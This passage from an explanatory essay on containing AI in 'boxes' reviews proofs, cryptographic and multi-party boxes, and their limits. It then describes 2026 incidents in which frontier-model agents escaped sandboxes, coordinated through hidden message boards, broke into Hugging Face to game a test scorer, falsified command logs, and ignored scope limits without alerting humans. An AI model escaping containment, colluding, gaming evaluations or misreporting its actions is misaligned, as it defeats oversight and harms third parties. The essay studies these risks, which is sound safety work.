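The exceptions also matter more for an AI box than for the history of software. A stolen password doesn't count as a software failure, but an AI that obtained one would still have escaped. The memory fault of 2014 began in the hardware, where programmers had no reason to think they needed a check. A perfect sandbox program would prevent escapes through the program itself, but its operators would still have to prevent escapes through the chips, the building and the staff.

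Even for the program alone, a guarantee requires a way to show that the sandbox has no holes. A sandbox with no holes and one with a single undiscovered hole could both survive every attack that anyone has tried, so their designers would have the same evidence and be equally confident. To tell the two apart, they would need a method that covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought to test.

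## Can a mathematical proof or encryption supply the guarantee?

Testing can't cover inputs that nobody thinks to try, but a mathematical proof can. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without adding up every pair. Any two even numbers can be written as 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, so their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), which is also even. A similar proof about a box would cover every strategy open to the AI, including those the box's designers never imagined.

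Some computer scientists have tried to prove that a box can contain an AI, and others have argued that a general proof is impossible. Both kinds of result apply to a *model*, a mathematical description of the box. Every such description leaves something out, so each result has to be read together with its assumptions.

### Does the halting problem rule out containment?

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that the limits of computing rule out guaranteed containment. Some programs eventually stop, or *halt*, while others run forever. In 1936, Turing proved that no program can correctly tell the two apart in every case.

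Suppose somebody has written a perfect harm checker. It reads any program, along with that program's input, and always answers correctly whether running it would harm humans. Now pick any program *T* and any input *I*, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. If *T* halts, do something that harms humans.

As long as running *T* is harmless in itself, the new program harms humans if and only if *T* halts. The checker's answer about the program therefore tells you whether *T* halts, without your ever having to run the program. This works for every *T* and *I*, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed no program can do. A perfect harm checker therefore can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that perfect containment can't either, because a program that stopped every harmful AI and let every harmless one run would need such a checker inside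 it.

The proof is correct, but it applies only to a single method that has to judge every possible program. Anyone who reads a program that prints the number 7 and stops can see that it is harmless. Whether a particular AI can be contained remains an open question.

Operators also choose which programs to run. They could use a checker that can return "don't know", and run only the programs it approves. The theorem then implies only that the checker will fail to approve some harmless programs, which is a nuisance but not a danger. This becomes a serious problem if those programs include every AI worth running.

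Containing a program also doesn't require predicting what it will do. A timer that cuts the power after an hour stops every program, including those that would have run forever, without identifying which ones those were. Walls and locks don't depend on such predictions either.

The theorem does rule out software that could inspect any AI's code and determine without error whether the AI is safe. It also assumes that "harm" has an exact definition. For today's language models, the lack of such a definition is the bigger obstacle. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces, so it's easy to show that the calculation will end, but it's much harder to say what people will do after reading the words.

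### What a verified sandbox proves

*Formal verification* means proving that a program meets its *specification*, an exact description of what it should do, on every possible input. Another program, the proof checker, then checks the proof line by line.

The best-known example relevant to boxing is seL4, a *kernel*, which is the central part of an operating system and keeps programs out of one another's memory. In 2009, its developers proved that its code, fewer than 10,000 lines, does what the specification requires. Later proofs showed that it stops programs from changing or reading data without permission. Verifying the kernel took about 20 person-years.

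If a boxed AI ran on such a kernel, it could try any sequence of requests and the kernel would still enforce the rules. That excludes a large class of third options. Some programmers say that software has holes only because somebody forgot a check, and a proof can show that no check is missing.

But the proof assumes, among other things, that the processor works as its manual describes, that memory keeps what a program stores there, and that no attached device bypasses the kernel. The memory fault of 2014 violated the second assumption. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let a program read memory the processor should have protected. No proof about the kernel's code could have ruled out this flaw. The proof about reading data also leaves out timing, so a program might still send a signal by varying how long its work takes.

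Proofs like this are quickly becoming easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. It doesn't matter that an AI wrote them, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof.

One of these proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which testing could not establish. It doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and a program with no memory errors can still do the wrong thing. Operators could now reasonably ask for proofs about all the software in a sandbox, whereas a few years ago they could have hoped for only one verified kernel.

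### Christiano's cryptographic box

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Christiano proposed a box that should hold even if its designers have overlooked a physical way for the AI to get out. He observed that computing gives off heat and radiation, and that it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. He wanted to use *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer process data without being able to read it, to ensure that these signals carried no information from the AI, rather than try to block them all.

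A stranger can add 3 and 5 for you without learning either number. You secretly add 40 to the first and 25 to the second, and hand over 43 and 30. The stranger returns 73, and you subtract 65 to get 8. *Fully* homomorphic encryption allows multiplication as well as addition. Those two operations on single bits are enough to build any calculation, so a computer can run a whole program this way without learning what the program is. The cryptographer Craig Gentry described the first such scheme shortly before Christiano wrote.

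The box works as follows:

1. The operators create a public key, which encrypts, and a private key, which decrypts. They keep the private key well away from the AI's computer.
2. They encrypt the AI's program and all the data it needs.
3. The computer runs the encrypted AI for a fixed time. The AI's answer comes out encrypted too.
4. The operators destroy the AI, then run an automatic check on the answer without decrypting it. The check produces one encrypted bit, "pass" or "fail", and they decrypt only that bit.
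5. If the answer fails, they delete it unread. If it passes, they decrypt it.

Christiano's main example was more ambitious. The operators would ask an unfriendly AI to design a friendly one, and the check would test whether the design was friendly. If the design passed, they would run the friendly AI under encryption and decrypt only its message.

The argument for safety is that, to anyone without the private key, an encrypted AI should look just like an encrypted harmless program of the same size and running time. If the AI had a noticeable effect on the world, people could use that effect to tell the two apart, which would break the encryption. So if nobody can break the encryption, the AI has no noticeable effect until somebody uses the private key.

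This argument doesn't depend on a list of routes, so it is the best reply to the third-option argument. Attackers exploited the memory fault by choosing which memory to access and how often. An AI under homomorphic encryption has no such choice, because the computer can't read the data and so can't change its next step in response to it. It performs the same operations in the same order whatever the AI is working out. This would have protected operators from the memory fault even if they didn't know it existed. One reader of Christiano's post suggested that the AI might spell out a message in the pattern of steps its program took, but that fails for the same reason.

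The box relies on assumptions instead of a list of routes out. A certain mathematical problem must be hard to solve, the private key must stay private, and the automatic check must never pass anything harmful.

Even with encryption, side channels remain a risk whenever someone uses the key. Christiano warned that a computer using the key gives off physical traces of it, which a sufficiently powerful AI might recover from detailed sensor data. He suggested doing those calculations on a quantum computer or, for the "fantastically paranoid", shredding the key, which would require another cryptographic tool to reveal the final answer.

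The encryption also keeps the operators from seeing what the AI does, so they can't watch it for signs of trouble, and if the check fails they learn nothing about why.

### Who checks the answer?

Yudkowsky objected to the check because the plan would be useful only if people could build a hostile superintelligence and prove that an AI it designed was friendly, but couldn't build a friendly AI themselves. He thought this combination very unlikely. The proofs he had in mind would start from a fairly simple program written by people with good intentions, and would show that it kept those intentions as it rewrote itself. They wouldn't work on a finished AI from a hostile source, which would require considerably stronger methods.

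Christiano replied that people were also very unlikely to build a friendly AI before a hostile one. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof, since checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it. People would need only a formal language for stating what "friendly" means. He conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem.

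They agreed that the main difficulty is testing whether the AI is friendly. When another reader predicted that any quarantine would miss something, the reply was that "The weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine." The test may reject good designs, but it must not accept a single bad one, because a superintelligence would search for the case it gets wrong. A proof checker can catch faulty reasoning but not a faulty definition. One skeptical reader said the hard part is "choosing the axioms".

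Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about friendly AI, because sixteen years later nobody has a definition of friendliness that a computer could check. Christiano's argument is stronger for narrower uses, which he added to the post after similar criticism. A computer can easily check the factors of a large number, or whether a short program correctly predicts a set of measurements. The check is reliable for tasks like these, but even a narrow output can still be dangerous.

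The AI can also decline to help. One reader imagined a dictator who locks an inventor in a dungeon and demands a superweapon. The inventor stalls while asking for more equipment. Another reader answered that a boxed AI couldn't stall like this, since it can't talk to its operators. But it could deliberately fail the check, hoping the operators would try again with a similar AI and more resources. Because the AI can choose to fail, each run lets out at least one bit that it controls.

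### Is the mathematical problem really hard?

Fully homomorphic encryption usually relies on the difficulty of a problem called *learning with errors*. A computer can quickly solve a thousand linear equations in a thousand unknowns. But if each equation is off by a small random amount, nobody knows an efficient way to find the unknowns. The problem is closely related to questions about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

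Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. As *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) points out, such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is easy to solve. Cryptographers trust that a problem is hard because experts have tried for years to solve it and failed. This is good evidence that the problem is hard for attackers of human ability, but a box for a superintelligence needs it to be hard for any attacker.

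By June 2026, an AI had found a weakness that human reviewers had missed in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that also relies on lattices. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the HAWK team had confirmed the attack and withdrawn the method from the competition.

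The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's particular lattice, so it doesn't carry over to homomorphic encryption. But it illustrates how sensitive a safety margin can be to a better attack. Suppose that breaking a box's encryption takes 2¹²⁸ operations. A machine that performs 10²⁰ operations per second would need about 108 billion years. An attack that halved the exponent would cut that to less than a fifth of a second. Operators who knew about the attack could restore the margin with larger keys, but they would have no reason to if only the AI knew about it.

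The next challenge came in August, when Daniel Simon published a draft describing a fast quantum method for lattice problems, including learning with errors. Simon's work in the 1990s had helped inspire the best-known quantum algorithm for breaking codes. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) recounts how specialists found gaps in the proof within days. Three researchers then proved that the method could not work, but left open whether another might.

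On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results that an unreleased Claude model had found. One describes a new quantum attack on the problems behind two widely used encryption standards. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a panel of cryptographers estimated the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations and found that it gave ordinary computers no new method of attack. It was also no better than existing attacks against simpler, less structured lattices, which designers can use for homomorphic encryption, though the encryption then runs somewhat more slowly. The other three papers support the security of lattice encryption.

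These results don't break the encryption that a box would use, and a quantum attack would in any case need a quantum computer, which a boxed AI on ordinary hardware doesn't have. But on December 5, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected methods, but they ruled out the new lattice-based standards and said they saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and existed before the researchers found them.

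The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), saw a benefit in AI's new skill at attacking the mathematical problems that encryption relies on. The world is already replacing its encryption, and he argued that problems that survive AI attacks will deserve more confidence than problems that only people have attacked. That is right, and it also applies to the boxes used to contain an AI. But Green made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems, and a safety guarantee has to rule out that possibility.

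The expert panel advised organizations to combine methods that rely on different areas of mathematics, so that one discovery can't defeat them all. Builders of a cryptographic box would find this advice hard to follow, because the practical forms of fully homomorphic encryption all rely on lattices.

If the assumption failed, the operators would lose their proof, but the AI wouldn't necessarily get out. It can't see its own encrypted form, so it would still need a way to carry out the attack from inside, or someone outside to do it. As with any other box, the operators would know of no way out but couldn't prove that none existed.

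### Splitting the AI among three computers

The July 2026 post *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposes a method that does not depend on a problem being hard to solve. It replaces homomorphic encryption with *secure multi-party computation*, a technique from the 1980s in which several computers jointly run a program without any of them learning anything about it. The same writer had earlier planned a quantum version in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, but later found that the underlying method leaked information.

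Someone using the technique to hide the number 5 picks a random number, say 3, and draws the line 5 + 3*x*. They count as on a clock with eleven hours, where 10 is followed by 0, so the line has the values 8, 0 and 3 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. They give one value to each of three computers. A computer that holds only the 8 learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret exactly one line passes through that point, and all the lines were equally likely. Any two computers together could draw the line and read off the secret.

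The computers can also calculate with numbers they don't know. Let the second secret be 4, hidden by the line 4 + 6*x*, so that the three computers receive 10, 5 and 0. Each computer adds its two values, which gives 7, 5 and 3. These lie on a new line that starts at 9, the sum of the two secrets. Multiplication takes more work because the product of two lines is a curve, and it takes three points to determine that curve. The method therefore needs at least three computers, and they have to exchange messages to turn the curve back into a line.

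Addition and multiplication are enough for any program, so the three computers can run an AI. The numbers each computer handles look completely random whatever the AI is doing. The post argues that if one computer blew up because the AI was dangerous, the explosion would reveal something about the AI, which the mathematics rules out even for an observer with unlimited computing power. The argument also covers routes that nobody has discovered, since any physical process inside a single computer can act only on random numbers.

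The proof applies to each computer separately. Two of them together hold enough to reconstruct everything, so a side channel between them would break the guarantee. The post's demonstration keeps all three parts on one machine. For real use, its author recommends shielding the computers and placing them at least a kilometer apart, because researchers have confirmed covert channels over up to 87.5 meters, but warns that even a kilometer may not be enough. The simple version also requires every computer to follow the rules, though more elaborate versions tolerate some that don't.

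This is progress on one of Christiano's three assumptions, but the third-option argument gives reason to doubt claims like "no side channel connects these three buildings." When the computation ends, somebody also has to combine the parts and look at the answer, so the operators still need a reliable check.

### What would it cost?

*FHE Can't Save Us*, a critique from 2024, accepts the theory of Christiano's box but objects to the slowdown from fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which it estimates at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times. Its own example shows an even larger slowdown, by a factor in the billions. Multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers took about nine seconds, compared with nanoseconds for ordinary numbers.

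An estimate by the mathematician Kun (2024) falls between the two. Kun generously estimated that one basic logical operation on encrypted bits takes about a millisecond without special hardware, and concluded that a directly converted program runs at least a million times slower. The table applies such figures to a calculation that normally takes an hour.

| Method | Slowdown | Time for one hour of ordinary computing |
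|---|---|---|
| Three computers, as in the 2026 demonstration | about 3 times | 3 hours |
| Encryption after several hardware breakthroughs | 100 times | 4 days |
| Encryption, at the critique's lower figure | 1,000 times | 6 weeks |
| Encryption, at Kun's minimum | 1,000,000 times | 114 years |

According to the critique, new chips could at best reduce the slowdown to a factor of 10 to 100, and only under highly optimistic assumptions. It also gives a formula in which the amount of computation doubles with every step in a chain of calculations. The formula is too pessimistic, because schemes like Gentry's can refresh the encrypted data as they go, which keeps the computation per step roughly constant.

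The threefold slowdown in the first row is too optimistic for a large AI. It comes from a simulation of the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that switch on and off, with no distance between the computers. A signal takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometer, long enough for a 3-gigahertz processor to run about 10,000 cycles. The computers can exchange many messages at once, but they must wait whenever one multiplication depends on the result of another.

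*FHE Can't Save Us* raises two further objections. AI companies earn money by deploying their systems, so few would volunteer to pay many times more for a version that almost nobody can use. And even if the box were cheap and worked, whoever held the keys would decide whether to release a superintelligence, which the critique describes as perhaps as dangerous as an unfriendly AI. Splitting the keys among several countries would reduce that danger. Cost and politics make it unlikely that anyone will build such a box soon, but they don't affect whether the proof is correct.

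### Giving the AI no reason to leave the room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) uses a proof about the AI's motives. The agent works in episodes and cares only about its rewards in the current one. A human operator sits with it in a sealed room, sets it tasks and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode. The agent therefore gains nothing from influencing the outside world, because the results could not affect its rewards before the episode ends.

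The agent could still go wrong by learning a false model of the world, such as one in which events outside the room affect its current reward. The design makes this unlikely by favoring models that need little memory to compute. Cohen and colleagues assume that a model that predicts accurately but includes these outside effects takes more memory than one that leaves them out. They prove that, if the preference for low memory use is strong enough, the agent will with high probability eventually settle on a harmless model.

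The theorem holds only "eventually," so it doesn't cover mistakes the agent makes while it is still learning. The agent is an idealization that needs far too much computation to build. The proof also assumes the room is secure. If the agent could get a signal out during an episode, it might recruit somebody to come back and interfere with its rewards before the door officially opened, so it would again have a reason to care about the outside.

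A secure room is easier to build for this agent than for most AIs. Opening the door would end the agent's chance of earning rewards, so it has no reason to persuade the operator to open it. But the theorem can't prove that the room is physically secure.

In *Guillotine*, a 2025 design for isolating dangerous AI models, the control software and hardware are designed together, and the AI runs on different processor cores from the software that supervises it. This separation should prevent the AI from studying its supervisor through the side channels that programs on a shared core can exploit. If these measures fail, the operators can use physical ones, such as mechanically disconnecting the network cables or flooding the data center. *Guillotine* does not include a proof that nothing can get out, but its physical measures work even against an escape by an unknown route, if somebody notices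 in time.

### Which third options does each approach exclude?

The proofs differ in what their models leave out, and so in the surprises they can rule out:

| Approach | Third options it excludes | Where a route could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Verified isolation software | Any hole in the verified code that would break its specification | Faulty chips, timing, attached devices, staff |
| Homomorphic encryption | Any signal from the computer while the AI runs, by known or unknown means | An unexpected solution to the hard problem, a leaked key, an answer that wrongly passes the check |
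| Three separate computers | The same signals from any one computer, even if the observer has unlimited computing power | A channel between the computers, a computer that breaks the rules, the final answer |
| Cohen and colleagues' agent | Plans that pay off only after the door opens | A leak from the room during an episode, mistakes made while learning |
| *Guillotine* (no proof) | Leaks through processor cores shared with the control software | Other flaws in the hardware, an escape that nobody notices in time |

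Operators could combine several of these approaches, for instance by using verified software to run the encryption inside a building designed like *Guillotine*'s, so that a flaw in one layer wouldn't be enough to break containment. But the protection from the first three approaches and *Guillotine* ends when the operators accept an answer and act on it. Only Cohen and colleagues' design also addresses what happens after that, and it relies on the AI's goals to do so.

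## What happened when sandboxes held frontier models in 2026?

Until recently, people arguing about AI boxes had to rely on thought experiments, role-plays and the occasional case of a circuit picking up a radio signal. In 2026, several developers of *frontier models*, the most capable AI models of their time, found that their agents had gone beyond the limits set for them. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps. The largest case began at OpenAI in May and led in July to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

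### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that limit the programs a model can run and the effects it can have beyond the sandbox. OpenAI also switched off internet access for some tasks and intended most agents to work without contact with one another. But agents that write software often need to install other people's software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a service on its own network.

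The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each of its 898 tasks, a model must attack a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do before choosing safeguards for their release, so it ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

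The models escaped through a component the sandbox relied on. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents combined several previously unknown flaws.

The table lists the agents' activity alongside OpenAI's responses. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's statement. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) is the source for the June 27 alert.

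| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | One team saw both kinds of activity in late May |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over an internal service | A second team, following up an automatic alert, found evidence of the activity |
| July 4–5 | Sent so much traffic that the service failed | Opened a security incident, closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the service |
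| July 7–8 | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | Restarted the tests |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Was still unaware |
| July 19 | Gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | Received a security alert and began stopping the tests |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

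The alert that stopped the tests came 54 days after the first unauthorized internet access. At least two teams encountered signs of the activity during that time, but the people who handled the July outage did not realize that agents had been exchanging messages. They erased the message board by accident when they rebuilt the service, and the agents had a new one within days.

OpenAI also had monitors that flag signs of misbehavior in a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned during the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior. In another retrospective test, adding the instructions and controls from the public version of ChatGPT made a model more than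 a hundred times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure.

### How 1,200 isolated agents came to work together

Three outside researchers examined the agents' behavior: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board in July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

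OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 percent ever used the board. But only one agent had to find a way to contact the others. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one, the chance that at least one agent would succeed would be about 86 percent. In the actual incident, one agent with an impossible task left a request for help where others might see it, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting.

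The impossible tasks led to much of what followed. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they got the flag. So they tried to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

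OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening and received full marks. Early reports, such as *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), said that the stolen material had raised the models' scores, but OpenAI later stated that the whole effort had not improved them.

According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to complete a task, and cheating on it, rather than trying to get free. This supports the old argument that an AI can have reasons to leave its box whatever its goal. Wijk and colleagues reach much the same view of the agents' motives. They had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in the scorer.

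Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked ruining them, to collect information for the others, so "trying to complete a task" does not describe everything the agents did. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to give it up but was persuaded to. OpenAI suspects that the habit of cooperating carried over from other training, in which it had taught models to work in teams.

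The agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent decided that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO". Of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90 percent took part. A few refused, and one proposal to email the owner of a private dataset failed because another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person.

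No agent tried to alert a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases where an agent considered it.

### How reliable is this account?

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. Some of the agents had also altered the record, and the logs in at least 96 transcripts contained false results for commands the agent had run. The cases the investigators found were small experiments meant to deceive the scorer rather than people.

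Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI chose both the investigators and what they could see. The inquiry covered only June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the first weeks of the activity and the intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster. The investigators couldn't query the main research model. It also wasn't their job to judge OpenAI's safeguards, so the explanation of why those failed comes largely from OpenAI.

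These limits matter more for the exact figures than for the main events. The message board survives as a separate record, and Hugging Face had reported the break-in before OpenAI could give an account of it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI employees had already described the activity in May at Black Hat, a security conference.

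### Claude Mythos Preview and the email in the park

In April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that a version of Claude Mythos Preview that was supposed to be in a sandbox had sent an unexpected email to a researcher who was eating lunch in a park. Booth describes this as a case of unauthorized access, and readers could easily take the story to mean that the model escaped unobserved.

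But according to Anthropic's system card for the model, a simulated user had told it to try to break out of the sandbox and find a way to message the researcher. The email therefore showed that the model could get out, but showed little about whether it would have done so without the instruction. Anthropic was more worried that the model then posted details of its success on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

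In the Hugging Face case, the instructions allowed the agents to attack one program through one flaw. A safety team would look to the first incident for evidence of whether the sandbox can contain the model if it tries to leave, and to the second for evidence of whether the model tries to leave at all.

### Escapes at OpenAI before and after July

On July 20, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to another model, which was trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and some of its failures were of kinds that pre-deployment tests had missed. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

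On September 20, after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its sandboxes, an agent in training got past them again. Its task involved looking up information. When it couldn't reach a search engine directly, it found a gap in the network filtering and contacted a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools.

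*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, gives more of OpenAI's explanation. An automatic monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it 3 minutes later. OpenAI judged the incident less serious than the earlier ones but abandoned the training run, even though its reward system already penalized this kind of escape.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorized behavior.

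It took 18 minutes to bring in a human in September, compared with 54 days in the summer. OpenAI learned from its failures in detection, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. Its record on prevention is less encouraging. OpenAI closed a route in early July, and the agents found another within days. It then rebuilt much of its security, but by late September a different agent had found a gap in the rebuilt security too.

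### Misconfigured tests and defeated barriers

In some of the year's incidents, the sandbox boundary was not in place, so the models did not have to hack through it. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests over the summer and found three in which a Claude model had reached real systems on the internet. 北京商报 reports that the company blamed misconfigured network isolation at outside organizations running the tests. In these incidents, models scanned public internet addresses, got into real servers and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Two affected companies found out only when Anthropic told them.

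Three in 141,000 is about one run in 47,000. Even at that low rate, a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should still expect a few such cases.

If a misconfigured test leaves a way out of the sandbox open, a model's escape is poor evidence of what it can break through. The escape can still reveal how the model behaves when nothing is stopping it, but that behavior needs careful interpretation, because a model that has been told it is in an exercise may mistake a real server for part of the exercise.

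By OpenAI's account, the company had restrictions in place and had tested them before the July incident, but the agents got past them using unknown flaws. The same is true of the sandbox in Anthropic's April test. OpenAI's September case falls somewhere between these and the misconfigured tests, because the filter was working but didn't cover the route the agent took. The companies have an interest in how people classify these events, because a previously unknown flaw makes them look better than a misconfiguration does, and an outside partner's misconfiguration makes them look better than their own.

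Other cases are harder to classify. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, in which agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. It also describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, sometimes under a name made to look like an administrator's. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

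Moody calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism for these agents. It does suggest a rebellion, and the agents in the Hugging Face case were trying to get a high test score. But a sandbox has to contain an agent regardless of why it tries to get out, so the choice of word makes little difference to whether these sandboxes were good enough.

### What the cases say about output limits and hidden hardware

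None of these sandboxes used a strict output limit. The first request for help on the July message board was 47 characters long, or 376 bits at eight bits per character. That is more than twice what Armstrong's three-answer oracle could send in a hundred replies. The agents later exchanged thousands of whole files. An agent that writes and runs software can't do its job through a channel as narrow as the oracle's, and OpenAI was not trying to make its agents do so.

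The incident does bear on an assumption behind such limits. Armstrong and O'Rourke's plan for using several oracles depends on the oracles having no opportunity to cooperate. OpenAI's agents had no approved way to cooperate, but they found one through names and notes that no designer had counted as output. A limit on only what each agent sends to its operators would not have covered any of this traffic.

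No one hid the computer from the models either. The agents could run programs in the sandbox and study how it responded, and their training had presumably covered much of the software they found there. So we can't tell from the year's events whether a model that knew nothing about its machine would have been easier to contain.

Over the days that the investigators studied, the agents put enormous effort into learning how OpenAI scored the test, but they never discovered that the check they feared did not exist. Nobody had planned to hide this from them. Their failure fits the claim that even a capable reasoner can't deduce a particular fact without evidence for it. But their ignorance did not make them any safer, because an agent that knew how the scoring worked would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face.

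### Poor engineering or a deeper limit?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the July incident shows more about the sandbox than about the models. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was never truly sealed, because OpenAI had let it connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, which operators often physically disconnect from the internet. Technology companies' safety standards are very lax by comparison.

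In *AI safety vs security*, Alderson is just as critical of the sandboxing in the second group of OpenAI incidents. He finds basic mistakes in it and was not surprised that the agents got around it, though he acknowledges that OpenAI may still have an explanation.

Better engineering would probably have been enough in these particular cases. A sandbox with no connection to anything that could reach the internet would have blocked the route the agents took. If OpenAI had acted on what its staff saw in late May, the July attack would not have happened, however good the models were at hacking.

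Others think engineering can't keep up for long. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said the company always tries to patch the holes models find, but "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do." Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, wants stronger containment but also wants people to prepare in case even the best practices aren't good enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, asked what we should expect from much more powerful models if this one could not be contained.

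There is some evidence that ordinary good practice is already inadequate. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, and security staff have long used them to isolate software they don't trust. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays the result of a test by the security company Trail of Bits, in which a version of GPT-5.6 specialized in cybersecurity broke out of a virtual machine. The tester had expected it to succeed but was struck by how often it did, and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is no longer enough. This doesn't rule out purpose-built sandboxes with fewer features to attack.

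The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Khlaaf and Alderson persuasively identify the decisions that let these agents out, but the rest of us learned which decisions mattered from the incidents, and OpenAI had believed its sandbox was sound. The argument from third options predicts this pattern, in which each flaw looks obvious once a model has exploited it. The cases confirm that capable models find routes their operators overlooked, but not that every box has such a route. They also can't show how a much better box would do against a superintelligence, because these models were about as capable as skilled human hackers.

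In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) harshly criticizes OpenAI's security. He is a cryptographer who tries not to work on AI and mostly wants to assess other people's arguments. He says a team saw an agent posting to the message board in May and did nothing, and that the company acted in July only because its service had crashed. According to Green, it then rebuilt the service without fixing a flaw elsewhere in its systems that had been public for weeks. He expects more cases to emerge because outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites.

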